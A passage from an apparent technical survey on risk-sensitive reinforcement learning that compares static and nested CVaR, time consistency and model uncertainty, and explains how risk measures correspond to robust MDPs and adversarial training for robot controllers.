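Nesting can also make a risk measure less pessimistic. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, point out that repeating a measure can give a higher or a lower score than applying it once, even for CVaR. For example, suppose a coin toss assigns a robot one of two jobs. One job pays 5 points for certain. The other pays 20 with probability 90% and loses 10 with probability 10%. Static CVaR at level 0.5 is 3.5, because the worst half of all outcomes includes the loss of 10. Nested CVaR first scores the risky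 job at 14 and the safe one at 5, then takes the worse half of the coin toss, which is the safe job, for a final score of 5. The possible loss doesn't affect this score because it occurs only in the risky job, which is the better half of the toss.

Static and nested scores agree for the mean and the worst case. They also agree for the entropic measure without discounting, because the exponential of a sum of rewards is the product of their exponentials. With discounting, they agree only if the entropic measure's parameter β is multiplied by γ at each step.

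### Abandoning a plan

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a decision tree in which a CVaR agent changes its plan. The agent starts at A, where it can take a guaranteed loss of 4 or go right. Going right earns 2 points with probability 90% and leads to B with probability 10%. At B, going right always gives 0, while going left earns 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 with probability 10%.

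| Plan after going right at A | Outcomes as of A | CVaR at A, α = 0.1 | CVaR at B, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right at B | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left at B | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 0.7 | −2 |

At A, the better plan is to turn left if the agent reaches B. The worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those that pass through B, so the CVaR at A is the average outcome at B, which is 0.7 for left and 0 for right. But if the agent reaches B and applies CVaR at level 0.1 again, it considers only the worst 10% of the outcomes still possible and turns right.

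Time consistency rules this out. If two plans earn the same reward now, and one scores at least as high as the other in every situation that could arise at the next step, it must also score at least as high now. Turning right scores higher at B, and the plans are identical if the agent never reaches B, so under a time-consistent measure the plan to turn left at B cannot score higher at A.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) restates the theorem that makes nesting central to this subject. Suppose a sequence of risk measures, one for each time step, gives zero to a stream of zero rewards, is monotone, and counts the current reward at face value. If the sequence is also time-consistent, it must have the nested form, built from one-step measures that can differ between steps.

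Some authors nevertheless describe a policy that is optimal for a static measure as time-consistent. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace the idea to Bellman's principle that later stages should not change a policy designed at the first stage. They call this principle vague because it does not specify which criterion applies later. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) makes the related point that, for static measures, the later problems a policy solves depend on which dynamic equations one uses. In the tree, turning left at B is wrong under CVaR at level 0.1 but right under the mean, which is the criterion the original objective implies there.

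*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning papers often use "dynamic risk measure" to mean a nested one. Formally, though, any sequence of one-step measures is dynamic, whether or not it is time-consistent.

### Committing in advance or nesting

An agent can optimize a static objective if it commits to its plan. In the tree, it would use α = 0.1 at A and switch to α = 1, the mean, on reaching B. In general, it needs some information about the past as well as its current state, and adding that information to the state allows dynamic programming to be used.

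Gagne and Dayan compare the approaches in a grid above a lava pit. An agent gains 3 points for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 for falling into the lava. It can slip downwards on any move, and slips twice as often when moving right as when moving left. With α = 0.18, the committed agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row, where an agent starting afresh with the same α would go left. An agent that applies static CVaR afresh at each square sets off to the right but turns back if it slips. The nested agent quits at the start. When α is much higher or lower, the three agents behave more alike.

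The strongest reason to commit to the original policy is that the static score is easy to understand. A fleet operator can state that the worst 5% of trips average −12 and check the claim against records. Iancu and colleagues add that a single static measure is easier to specify and calibrate from data. A changed preference at B does no harm if the software keeps following the original policy, but it matters if the agent replans at each step or if a person who sees only the remaining risk can override the agent.

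A nested objective requires no commitment and has a Bellman equation on the original states. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) introduced Markov risk measures, in which the one-step measure can depend on the past only through the current state, so the value of what follows is a function of that state alone. The paper derives Bellman equations for finite and discounted infinite horizons, and proves that a risk-averse form of policy iteration converges. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures and Non-linear Function Approximation* (Lam, Verma and colleagues, 2023) uses the nested objective because it is time-consistent and guarantees an optimal policy that needs no memory of earlier states.

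Nested CVaR can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their tree so that a chain of three unlikely events after B leads to a loss of 5, which has a probability of one in 10,000 as seen from A. Nested CVaR at level 0.1 carries the −5 back through every step, so going right scores −5 and the agent accepts the certain loss of 4. Managers interviewed by Iancu and colleagues had a similar concern about compounding, and the nested score has no simple interpretation to offset this drawback.

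Nested risk is also harder to estimate. A single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of a mean, but Lam and colleagues need several draws from the same state and action to estimate a coherent risk measure, and assume a simulator to supply them. A physical robot usually cannot return to exactly the same state.

Ruszczyński and Zhang reduce this burden by redefining the one-step measure. They draw a small batch of N next states, apply a risk measure to the batch, and average the result over all possible batches. If the batch measure is the worst case and N is 2, the score is the average of the worse of two draws, which is a coherent distortion measure with g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)². It values a fair coin at 0.25 and two nested coins at 0.5. The measure still compounds over the stages, though. Their bound on the total loss incurred while learning contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is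 the number of stages. The nested measure can multiply the probability of a path by at most this same factor.

Designers can also use different measures at different steps. Iancu and colleagues show that applying a coherent measure at one step and the mean at the others never gives a more cautious score than applying that measure once to the total. For the two coins, applying CVaR at level 0.5 to the first and the mean to the second gives 0.5, the same as static CVaR. The closest time-consistent measure that is always at least as cautious as the static one comes from enlarging the static measure's risk envelope until it is rectangular. For CVaR, the resulting measure becomes more conservative at later steps.

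Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained neural networks with static and nested objectives to hedge a one-year option on four bank stocks by trading every day, at CVaR levels from 0.075 down to 0.01. The static objective reduced the risk of the final loss over the full year the most. Over shorter horizons the nested policy had consistently lower risk, and its risk fell as expiry approached, whereas the static policy's risk rose. Each policy did best on the criterion closest to its training objective, so the result supports nesting only for a trader who cares about the remaining risk during the year.

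### One model or a new one at every step

Model uncertainty depends on both the distribution ν and whether the model changes during an episode. Benyamine and colleagues call the uncertainty static if the unknown model stays fixed for the whole episode, and resampled if the environment draws a new one from ν at every step.

Suppose a robot passes through two automatic gates and earns a point for each one that opens. The designers think each gate is equally likely to always open or never open. If the gates are different and their conditions are independent, the average return is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the model, with the same probabilities as for the two coins. Static model risk with CVaR at level 0.5 gives 0.5, and nested model risk gives 0. If the robot instead passes twice through one gate whose condition never changes, the return is 0 or 2, and both objectives give 0. If that gate's condition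 is drawn independently for each visit, static model risk gives 0.5 again.

Nested model risk is therefore not excessively cautious when one unknown condition affects every step in the same way. But, like the Bellman equation for the lobby with two doors, it leaves out the value of learning, because it uses the full distribution ν again at every step. Static model risk with a fixed model includes that value.

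A fixed unknown model can also make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Iancu and colleagues give an example that amounts to two tosses of a bent coin that lands heads with probability 40% or 60%. A bet loses 100 if the tosses differ. Before the first toss, the chance that they differ is 48% under either model, so the worst-case average loss is 48 and the agent prefers the bet to a certain loss of 50. After the first toss, whatever the result, the worst-case average loss is 60 and the agent prefers the certain loss. If the adversary could choose the bias separately for each toss, as rectangularity allows, the worst-case average loss would be 60 from the start and the agent's preference would not change.

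Even for the mean return, the Bellman equation can fail when an unknown transition model stays fixed. Benyamine and colleagues consider a process that earns 1 point per step until it ends. After each step it continues with an unknown probability X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the average return is 2 log 2, about 1.386, but inserting this value into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives 1.347. The equation's solution is 1.333, which is the average return if the environment draws a new X at each step. A fixed X makes long runs more likely, because a process that has already continued once probably has a high X. The chance of continuing twice is 1/3 with a fixed X and 1/4 with a new X each time.

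### When dynamic programming survives

Benyamine and colleagues determine which risk measures allow static model risk to satisfy a Bellman equation on the original states for every problem in a broad class. These problems have finitely many states and actions, known rewards, discounted returns and a convex set of possible models. The uncertain transition probabilities out of different states are independent, which is the probabilistic counterpart of s-rectangularity.

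They consider two requirements. The Bellman equation must give the correct value of every policy that depends only on the current state, and the Bellman optimality equation must give the correct optimal value. In both of their theorems, the same measures meet the two requirements. Both theorems assume that ρ is law-invariant and does not give every outcome the same score. One also assumes monotonicity, while the other instead assumes a form of continuity under which small changes in the quantiles cause only small changes in the score.

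| Assumption about ρ | Model fixed for the episode | New model at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Worst case, best case | Worst case, best case, mean |
| Continuous | None | Mean |

CVaR, VaR, the Wang transform and the entropic measure are absent. The proof first shows that a Bellman equation requires ρ to be positively homogeneous, which excludes the entropic measure, and additive, meaning that ρ of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their ρ values. CVaR is not additive in this sense. Two independent quantities, each uniform on [0, 1], have CVaRs of 0.25 at level 0.5, which add up to 0.5, but the CVaR of their sum is 0.67. By an existing theorem in statistics, the only monotone measures that are additive in this sense are weighted averages of entropic measures. Positive homogeneity narrows these to the worst case, the mean, the best case and mixtures of the three,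 and a final step excludes the mixtures.

The theorems do not cover nested measures because, although each one-step measure is law-invariant, their combination, applied to a total, is not. Nested CVaR at level 0.5 gives the two coins a score of 0. If a single draw decided the total, with the same probabilities of 0, 1 and 2, the score would be 0.5. The scores differ because nested CVaR depends on when the agent learns the result.

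Nested model risk therefore has a Bellman equation for any monotone and translation-invariant ρ, and value iteration converges to its unique solution. That solution generally differs from the static model risk of any policy. Benyamine and colleagues also show that using one measure in the objective and another in the Bellman equation does not enlarge the list, so no per-step level makes the equation reproduce static CVaR in every problem.

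The theorems do not rule out other methods for static model risk, such as adding information to the state or improving the policy by gradient steps. But with a fixed model, optimising the mean or a percentile is NP-hard, and Benyamine and colleagues list the complexity for CVaR as unknown.

### Questions for choosing an objective

If the designer would still be concerned after learning the exact transition probabilities, the concern is about chance, and one of the two return objectives is appropriate. If knowing those probabilities would remove the concern, the designer needs a model objective. A designer with both concerns can apply a return objective to episodes simulated from many models, or combine separate risk measures for chance and model uncertainty.

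When the risk comes from chance, the choice depends on whether anyone will reconsider the plan during an episode. Static return risk suits a system that follows a fixed policy to the end and that people judge by its record over many episodes. Nested return risk is better if the system replans along the way or if operators must be able to justify the remaining risk at every stage. Its per-step risk level should reflect the number of steps. One can check the result by simulating the policy and calculating the static CVaR of its returns.

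When the model is uncertain, the choice depends on whether the unknown part stays the same throughout an episode and whether the agent can learn about it. For example, the weight of a load is fixed, and a robot can learn it by lifting the load. Static model risk can reward that learning, if the problem is small enough to solve exactly or a good approximate policy is acceptable. If conditions change independently at each step, favourable and unfavourable ones partly cancel out, and an ordinary MDP with averaged transition probabilities may be adequate.

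Nested model risk suits designers who want protection at every step or who need a Bellman equation because the problem is large. Its disadvantages are smallest when a single condition, such as ice, makes every step worse at once.

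## When risk aversion and worst-case robustness are the same problem

Every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case average over a set of reweighted distributions, called its risk envelope. In a Markov decision process, these are distributions over whole episodes, next states or transition models, depending on the objective. A risk-averse agent is easier to compare with a robust one when the reweighting is translated into changes in transition probabilities. Each objective then has its own adversary, and these adversaries differ in how much they can change the probabilities and what information they require.

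### One budget for the whole episode

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, made this translation for static CVaR. They fix a policy and a number of steps T, so that the process is a Markov chain with transition probabilities P_t(s′ | s). An adversary multiplies each probability by a factor δ_t(s′ | s) ≥ 0, and the new probabilities out of each state must still add up to one. Along any path, the product of the factors may not exceed a budget η ≥ 1. For rewards, their Proposition 1 reads

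CVaR_{1/η}(G) = min over δ of E[G | P̂], where δ₁δ₂⋯δ_T ≤ η along every path,

and P̂ is the changed chain. CVaR at level α is therefore the average return under the worst change that a budget of 1/α allows.

The two fair coins each pay 0 or 1 point, and α = 0.5 gives the adversary a budget of 2. The adversary can make the first coin always show 0, but this doubles the probability of that outcome and uses the whole budget, so the second coin must stay fair. The average total falls from 1 to 0.5, which is the static CVaR. Fixing only the second coin has the same effect. Fixing both would lower the average to 0, the nested value, but it would multiply the probability of two zeros by 4, which exceeds the budget.

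In the proof, a path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so an adversary that multiplies each transition probability by a factor multiplies the path's probability by the product of those factors. This product lies between 0 and η and averages one under the original chain. These are exactly the conditions that the worst-case formula for CVaR at level 1/η places on a reweighting of paths.

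However, the proof treats every path reweighting that meets these conditions as a product of factors, which is wrong if each factor can depend only on the time, the current state and the next state. Suppose there are three fair coins, α is 0.5, and the state records only the latest coin. The worst half of the eight paths consists of the four with at most one point, so CVaR is 0.75. To reach this value, the adversary must give each of those four paths a probability of 1/4. When the second coin shows 0, the third must be fair if the first coin also showed 0, but must always show 0 if the first showed 1. An adversary that sees only the second coin cannot do both, and the lowest average it can reach is 0.875.

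The equivalence does hold if the factors can depend on the history, which is how Grand-Clément states it. Any distribution over paths splits into next-state probabilities that are each conditional on everything so far, so the adversary can then produce every path reweighting. The factors rarely need the full history, because CVaR's worst reweighting depends only on the final return. If the policy uses only the time, the state and the reward earned so far, the factors need only those too, and in the three-coin example the running total is enough.

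The adversary's remaining budget depends on which outcomes have occurred. In the three-coin example, the adversary starts with a budget of 2 and raises the first coin's chance of showing 0 from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of 1.5. If the coin shows 0, the remaining budget is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33, so the adversary can raise the next coin's chance of showing 0 to at most 2/3. If the coin shows 1, whose probability was multiplied by 0.5, the remaining budget is 2/0.5 = 4, enough to make both remaining coins show 0. Making a good outcome less likely therefore leaves the adversary a larger budget if that outcome occurs.

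The translation also becomes less exact when the policy randomises. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between a route that always returns 18 and one that always returns 10. CVaR at level 0.5 is 10, because the adversary can reweight the robot's coin. An adversary that could change only the transition probabilities could not lower the average below 14. Grand-Clément notes that for random policies the adversary's options depend on the policy and include changing the action probabilities, which a standard robust MDP doesn't allow.

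CVaR can also lead to other adversaries. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (Achab and Neu, 2021) keeps two averages for each state and action, one over the worst fraction α of returns and one over the rest. At each step, it combines the reward with both averages for every possible next state and splits the result again. Achab and Neu show that this corresponds to a robust MDP that meets none of the usual rectangularity assumptions. For ten coins at α = 0.5, the lower average is 4.5, compared with 3.8 for static CVaR and 0 for nested CVaR. Averaging within each half at every step removes the extremes, so this adversary is weaker than the one behind static CVaR.

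### A new budget at every step

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that minimising a nested risk measure built from certain coherent measures is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. The idea is to replace the one-step measure in the nested Bellman equation with its worst-case form:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

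Here 𝒫(s, a) is the measure's risk envelope around the reference probabilities P(· | s, a). For CVaR, it is the set of probability distributions p with p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/α for every s′. The equation above is the Bellman equation of an (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP. It has only one solution, so the risk-averse and robust problems have the same values and the same optimal policies.

Osogami uses a concave function to describe how far the probabilities can deviate. For a coherent distortion measure, that function is the distortion function g, because the adversary can raise the probability of any set of next states from u to at most g(u).

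Conversely, every (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP is a nested risk problem. The one-step risk measure at each state and action is the worst expected value over that pair's set of transition probabilities, and this measure is coherent. It may have to differ between states, and it may depend on which next state occurs as well as on that state's value and probability.

Because each state-action pair has its own set, the adversary gets a new budget at every step. Suppose a robot makes 20 independent crossings per episode, each with a 1% chance of failure, for an average of 0.2 failures. With α = 0.1, the nested adversary can raise the chance of failure to 10% on every crossing, which raises the average to 2. The static adversary can multiply the probability of any whole episode by at most 10, which raises the average only to about 1.18. Chow and colleagues consider nested risk very conservative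 for this reason.

The definition of nested risk determines whether the adversary's sets depend on the policy. The Markov risk measures that Ruszczyński introduced apply the one-step measure after mixing in the policy's random choice of action, so the adversary's set generally changes with the policy. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) instead applies the measure to the next state separately for each action and then averages over actions, so the sets don't depend on the policy, as in a standard robust MDP. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

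This choice affects training. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with exact gradients reaches the global optimum of their objective when there are finitely many states and actions and the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state. They cite earlier work showing that the objective based on Markov risk measures may lack the property that makes this possible, even in this setting.

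### Reweighting transition models

Queeney and Benosman extend the correspondence to nested model risk. They take a reference distribution ν over transition models, with independent uncertainty at each state and action, and apply a coherent distortion measure to it at every step. Their Theorem 1 shows that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem, in which the agent maximises its average return under the worst distribution over models in a set around ν.

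The proof begins with the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Translation invariance and positive homogeneity allow the reward and discount factor to move inside the risk measure. The measure then applies to the Bellman target, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This target is random only because the model is random. In its worst-case form, the measure is the minimum expected target over reweighted versions β of ν. Since the adversary chooses β separately for each state and action, the minimisations combine into one over the whole problem. The argument requires coherence but not the distortion property, which matters for estimating the measure.

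A further step in their appendix simplifies the adversary. The target is linear in the transition probabilities, so averaging it over models gives the same result as using the average model

P̄(s′ | s, a) = E_β[P(s′ | s, a)].

The distributionally robust problem is therefore an ordinary robust MDP whose uncertainty set consists of these mixtures. Grand-Clément proves a more general version of this result for distributionally robust MDPs. If the environment draws a new model at every step and the choices at different states are independent, only the average model matters.

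In the loading yard, let the chance of getting stuck again be 2% or 10%, with equal probability under ν. The risk measures then imply these sets:

| Risk measure over models | Largest weight on either model | Implied chance of getting stuck | Worst average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 6% | 17.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.625 | 5% to 7% | 17.2 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 0.77 | 3.8% to 8.2% | 16.7 |
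| CVaR, α ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 2% to 10% | 16 |

No risk measure over the models can raise the chance of getting stuck above 10%, its value in the worse model. If CVaR at level 0.05 were applied to next states instead, with the average chance of 6% as the reference, the adversary could make the robot get stuck every time. A risk-averse agent can therefore be far less cautious about models than about outcomes at the same α.

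The objective in Theorem 1 is the policy's return averaged over models. The equivalence requires drawing a new model at every step, rather than once per episode, unless an episode never visits the same state and action twice.

Queeney and Benosman's theorem also covers a limit on safety costs. One adversary chooses the worst distribution for the reward and another chooses the worst for the costs. A policy that satisfies this constraint keeps its average cost within the limit under every distribution in the set. Its reward guarantee may come from a different distribution, so the two worst cases need not be possible at the same time.

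### Penalties instead of limits

The entropic risk measure has no fixed risk envelope because it isn't positively homogeneous. Measures that satisfy the other three axioms of coherence still have a worst-case form, in which the adversary can choose any distribution but pays a penalty for it:

ρ(Z) = min over p of { E_p[Z] + D(p) }.

The penalty D(p) is added to the agent's score, so the adversary departs from the reference only when the damage exceeds the penalty. Risk measures of this form are called convex when applied to costs and concave when applied to rewards. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it.

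Zhang and colleagues extend this to sequential problems, which they call soft robust MDPs. At every step the adversary chooses any transition probabilities and is penalised for their distance from the reference. They prove that the values equal those of nested risk with the matching measure, again by inserting the worst-case form into a Bellman equation with a unique solution. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, and the adversary can use the same transition probabilities each time a given state and action occur. A penalty that is either zero or infinite gives the standard robust MDP. They recommend the soft version when no explicit uncertainty set is available.

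For the entropic measure, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, divided by the caution parameter β. Osogami proved the corresponding result for the expected exponential utility of the total cost. With a 4% chance of getting stuck in the yard and β = 0.1, the adversary raises the chance to 69%. This lowers the average return from 18.4 to −7.8, and adding the penalty of 16.3 gives an entropic score of about 8.5. At β = 0.01, the penalty for any given change is ten times as large, so the chance rises only to 5.9% and the score is 18.05.

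This adversary also explains why the unit of reward matters. If every return doubles, the damage from any given change doubles while the penalty for it stays the same, so at β = 0.1 the adversary raises the chance of getting stuck to 99%. An adversary limited to a fixed set of distributions would make the same choice as before.

The penalty for changing the distribution over whole paths is the sum of the expected penalties at each step, because the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This also explains why the static and nested entropic scores agree without discounting. EVaR puts a limit of −log α on the same divergence over the whole episode instead of penalizing it. The divergence is the average, under the adversary's distribution, of the log ratio of each path's new probability to its old one, so EVaR's adversary can exceed the limit on some paths if it stays far enough below it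 on others. CVaR's adversary must keep the log ratio within the limit on every path. In the yard at α = 0.05, CVaR's adversary raises the chance of getting stuck from 4% to 80%, while EVaR's raises it to about 97%.

### As α approaches zero

As α falls towards zero, CVaR's budget 1/α grows without limit, and CVaR approaches the worst outcome that has positive probability. With finitely many outcomes, CVaR equals the worst one whenever α is no larger than that outcome's probability, so in the yard every α up to 4% gives −20. For ten coins, static CVaR is 0 only when α is at most 1/1,024, whereas nested CVaR is already 0 at α = 1/2.

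As α approaches 0, the static and nested problems coincide. Chow and colleagues show that at α = 0, the value of each action in their Bellman equation depends on the worst next state with positive probability, however unlikely that state is. This can make the limit useless with a simulator that adds normally distributed noise, because almost any state can follow any action, and all policies may look equally bad.

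When CVaR is applied to uncertainty about the model, its limit is the worst average return over the support of ν, meaning the models possible under ν. This is the robust MDP objective, as in the framework of Benyamine and colleagues. It is less extreme than the corresponding limit for risk aversion about outcomes, because the agent still averages over chance within the worst model.

### Which uncertainty sets are risk measures

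The worst-case average over any set of distributions is a coherent risk measure, because every average satisfies the four axioms and taking the minimum preserves them. So for a fixed policy, a robust MDP gives a coherent risk measure of the return, even if its uncertainty set is not rectangular. The measure's envelope contains the path distributions that the policy produces under the permitted models. These distributions change with the policy, so the same set of models usually gives a different risk measure for each policy.

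Few of these measures are distortion measures. A set that allows extra ice but no extra rain gives a measure that is not law-invariant, and EVaR, which comes from a Kullback–Leibler set, is not comonotonically additive. A set gives a coherent distortion measure only if it produces the same worst-case averages as capping the probability of every event at g(u), where u is the event's original probability.

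One common uncertainty set does pass this test. It lets the adversary move a total probability of ε between outcomes that are already possible. The adversary takes this probability from the best outcomes and gives it to the worst, which corresponds to g(u) = min(u + ε, 1) for u > 0. For the five equally likely returns −20, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is −1.4. This is a coherent distortion measure, but it isn't CVaR at any level, because CVaR can multiply a rare outcome's probability only by a limited factor, whereas this adversary can add 0.1 to the worst outcome's probability however small it was.

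### What reweighting cannot cover

CVaR and the other measures here reweight a reference distribution, so any outcome with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. If the reference comes from summer crossings and includes no ice, the adversary cannot add any, even as α approaches zero. Similarly, an adversary that reweights a distribution ν over models can choose only mixtures of models that ν already includes.

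Some uncertainty sets do allow new events. Grand-Clément describes sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The adversary can alter each of several estimated models, as long as the changes are small on average, and the agent faces the mean of the altered models. If the distance is the amount of probability moved and the limit is three percentage points, the mean model can include a 3% chance of ice even though none of the original models had any. A risk measure can account for ice only if the reference model already gives it some probability. A 0.1% chance there becomes at most 2% under CVaR at level 0.05. Queeney and Benosman likewise warn that the robustness of their method depends on the user's choice of ν and the risk measure.

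Even when the reference includes every relevant event, a hand-chosen uncertainty set may not match any α. Suppose the yard's failure rate is estimated at 4% but could be 10%, and a bridge's is estimated at 1% but could be 5%. Nested CVaR needs α = 0.4 for the yard and α = 0.2 for the bridge. Setting a separate level for each place doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a crossing ends in delivery 90% of the time, in a delay 6%, and with the robot stuck 4%, and only the last figure might double, at the expense of deliveries. Setting α = 0.5 allows for that doubling, but it also lets the adversary double the chance of a delay, which the designer believes is exactly 6%.

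A risk-averse policy can still do well outside its formal guarantee. Chow and colleagues trained policies to cross a grid with 80 obstacles, then tested them on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved to a neighbouring cell. The policy trained for average cost failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, while a policy trained with CVaR at level 0.11 failed in 5. Successful runs cost an average of 18.1 for the first policy and 18.9 for the second. Proposition 1 doesn't explain this result, because a collision in a cell that was free during training had probability zero. More likely, the risk-averse policy took longer routes that left more room around the obstacles. This helps when obstacles move slightly, but it might not help against a different change.

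### Using 1/α to choose a risk level

A designer can choose α from the model errors that seem plausible by treating 1/α as a limit on how much the model understates the probability of any path. If, under the chosen policy, the true probability of every path is at most 1/α times its assumed probability, the true average return is at least as high as the static CVaR computed with the assumed model. For example, suppose one crossing of the yard has an assumed failure rate of 4% and a true rate of up to 10%. The true rate is then at most 2.5 times the assumed rate, so α should be 1/2.5 = 0.4. CVaR at that level is 16, which equals the average return at a failure rate of 10%. This guarantee holds whether or not the adversary can see the history, because the larger set of history-dependent changes includes any true model that meets the condition.

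Over several steps, the factors multiply.

| Largest factor at each changed step | Number of changed steps | Budget 1/α | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 15.6 | 0.064 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 6.7 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 91 million | 0.00000001 |

Static CVaR therefore suits errors that are small or affect only a few steps. Chow and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on the number of things that can go wrong. If the failure rate might be 2.5 times too low on all 20 crossings, the formal guarantee requires an extremely small α. A larger α may still protect well enough in practice, since the path with 20 failures is very unlikely. The designer can check this by simulating the policy with the higher rate. Nested CVaR covers the same error at α = 0.4 for any number of steps, but it also guards against every other change within a factor of 2.5 at each step.

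Chow and colleagues present CVaR as a single framework for chance and model error. It does address both, but one limit, 1/α, on how much path probabilities can be scaled up has to cover the two together. Suppose the designer wants a guarantee for the worst 20% of episodes, and the true path probabilities could be up to four times the assumed ones. The first requirement needs a factor of 5 and the second a factor of 4, so the limit must be 5 × 4 = 20, which means α = 0.05. Setting α = 0.2 would cover the worst 20% of episodes under the assumed model but allow for no error in that model.

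When the measure applies to models, the budget limits how much more likely the adversary can make bad models than they are under ν. If icy conditions have a probability of 10% under ν, and ice is the worst case for the policy, then CVaR at level 0.1 evaluates the policy as if ice were certain. At level 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of ice to 50%. The designer can start from the least likely condition that the policy must handle and set α to its probability under ν. If that probability is little more than a guess, α is just as uncertain.

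## Why a risk measure can do without an adversary, and when it cannot

An agent that maximises a coherent risk measure is solving a max-min problem, because the measure is a worst-case average, but most risk-averse training methods use no adversary. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent policies and values, minimax training usually does need one, because the worst case for a given policy is harder to find.

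### Three ways to build an adversary

One option is to train a second agent to disturb the first. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) did this with simulated robots. In one task, a one-legged hopper learns to move forward while an adversary pushes its foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The robot learns for several rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed robot, and the cycle repeats. The method is based on the idea that an error in mass or friction acts like an extra force, so a robot that withstands pushes should also withstand such errors. Even with no disturbance, the trained robots received higher rewards than conventionally trained ones on four of five tasks and did equally well on the fifth.

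Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to optimise CVaR over possible environments. The adversary steers training towards the robot's worst outcomes, and a stronger adversary steers it towards a smaller fraction of them, so the limit on the adversary's force plays the role of α. But no formula converts one into the other. CVaR depends on how likely each disturbance is, whereas this adversary may push as hard as the limit allows at every step, however rare such pushes are in reality.

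The adversary can also act through the agent's controls. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study two versions of this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability δ, much like a sudden shove. This version is a robust MDP with a rectangular set of models. The value of a step is 1 − δ times the value of the agent's action plus δ times the value of the adversary's. Because the two actions appear in separate terms, the agent can choose its best action without anticipating the adversary's, and some optimal policy is deterministic.

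In the second version, the system carries out a blend of the two actions, (1 − δ)a + δā, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight. The agent may need to randomise in this version. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, δ is 0.5, and the reward is the square of the blended action. Any fixed action a gets zero reward, because the adversary can cancel it with −a. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1 gets at least 0.25 on average, because the adversary must choose its action before seeing the result of the toss.

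If the simulator is adjustable, the adversary can choose physical settings instead of forces or actions. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method…* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) considers uncertain quantities that stay fixed during an episode, such as small manufacturing differences between mass-produced robot arms. The critic, the network that predicts returns, takes these quantities as inputs, so the method can use gradient steps to search for the setting with the lowest predicted return while training the policy to do better in that setting.

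### The costs of adversarial training

A policy and an adversary trained together may never converge to the max-min solution. Suppose a load weighs between 0 and 2 kg, and a policy tuned for a load of θ kg has an average return of −(θ − ω)² when the true load is ω kg. The max-min solution is θ = 1, which never averages less than −1. But if the adversary's initial estimate of the worst load is slightly below θ, gradient steps lower that estimate to 0 kg and θ moves toward it. Training ends with θ = 0, which averages −4 when the load is 2 kg.

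Tanabe and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping several candidate settings. The policy trains against the candidate with the lowest predicted return, and the algorithm redraws candidates that are too close to another or are rarely the worst. In the example, candidates at 0 and 2 kg would keep θ near 1. But with neural networks, the predicted return can have many local minima, and finding the true worst setting is intractable in general.

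An adversary can also be too strong. RARL becomes unstable when the permitted forces are very large, and a robot learns nothing from an adversary that always wins. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the adversary for the ratio of the controller's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the adversary's reward only if the cost more than quadruples. On a double inverted pendulum, Lee and Lee's controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force level, including one beyond the training range, and for eight of nine combinations of masses. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. The ratio comes from robust control theory, but Lee and Lee prove no worst-case guarantee for it.

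*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) gives evidence that averaging over a whole group of adversaries during training may reduce robustness. One variant of the paper's method performed poorly even against the worst adversary in the group it trained with.

A policy that survives a learned opponent may still fail under some permitted disturbance, because the opponent may have missed the worst one. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) compared RARL with controllers that are provably stable under all disturbances within fixed bounds. Under adversarial disturbances within those bounds, RARL either became unstable or had much larger losses.

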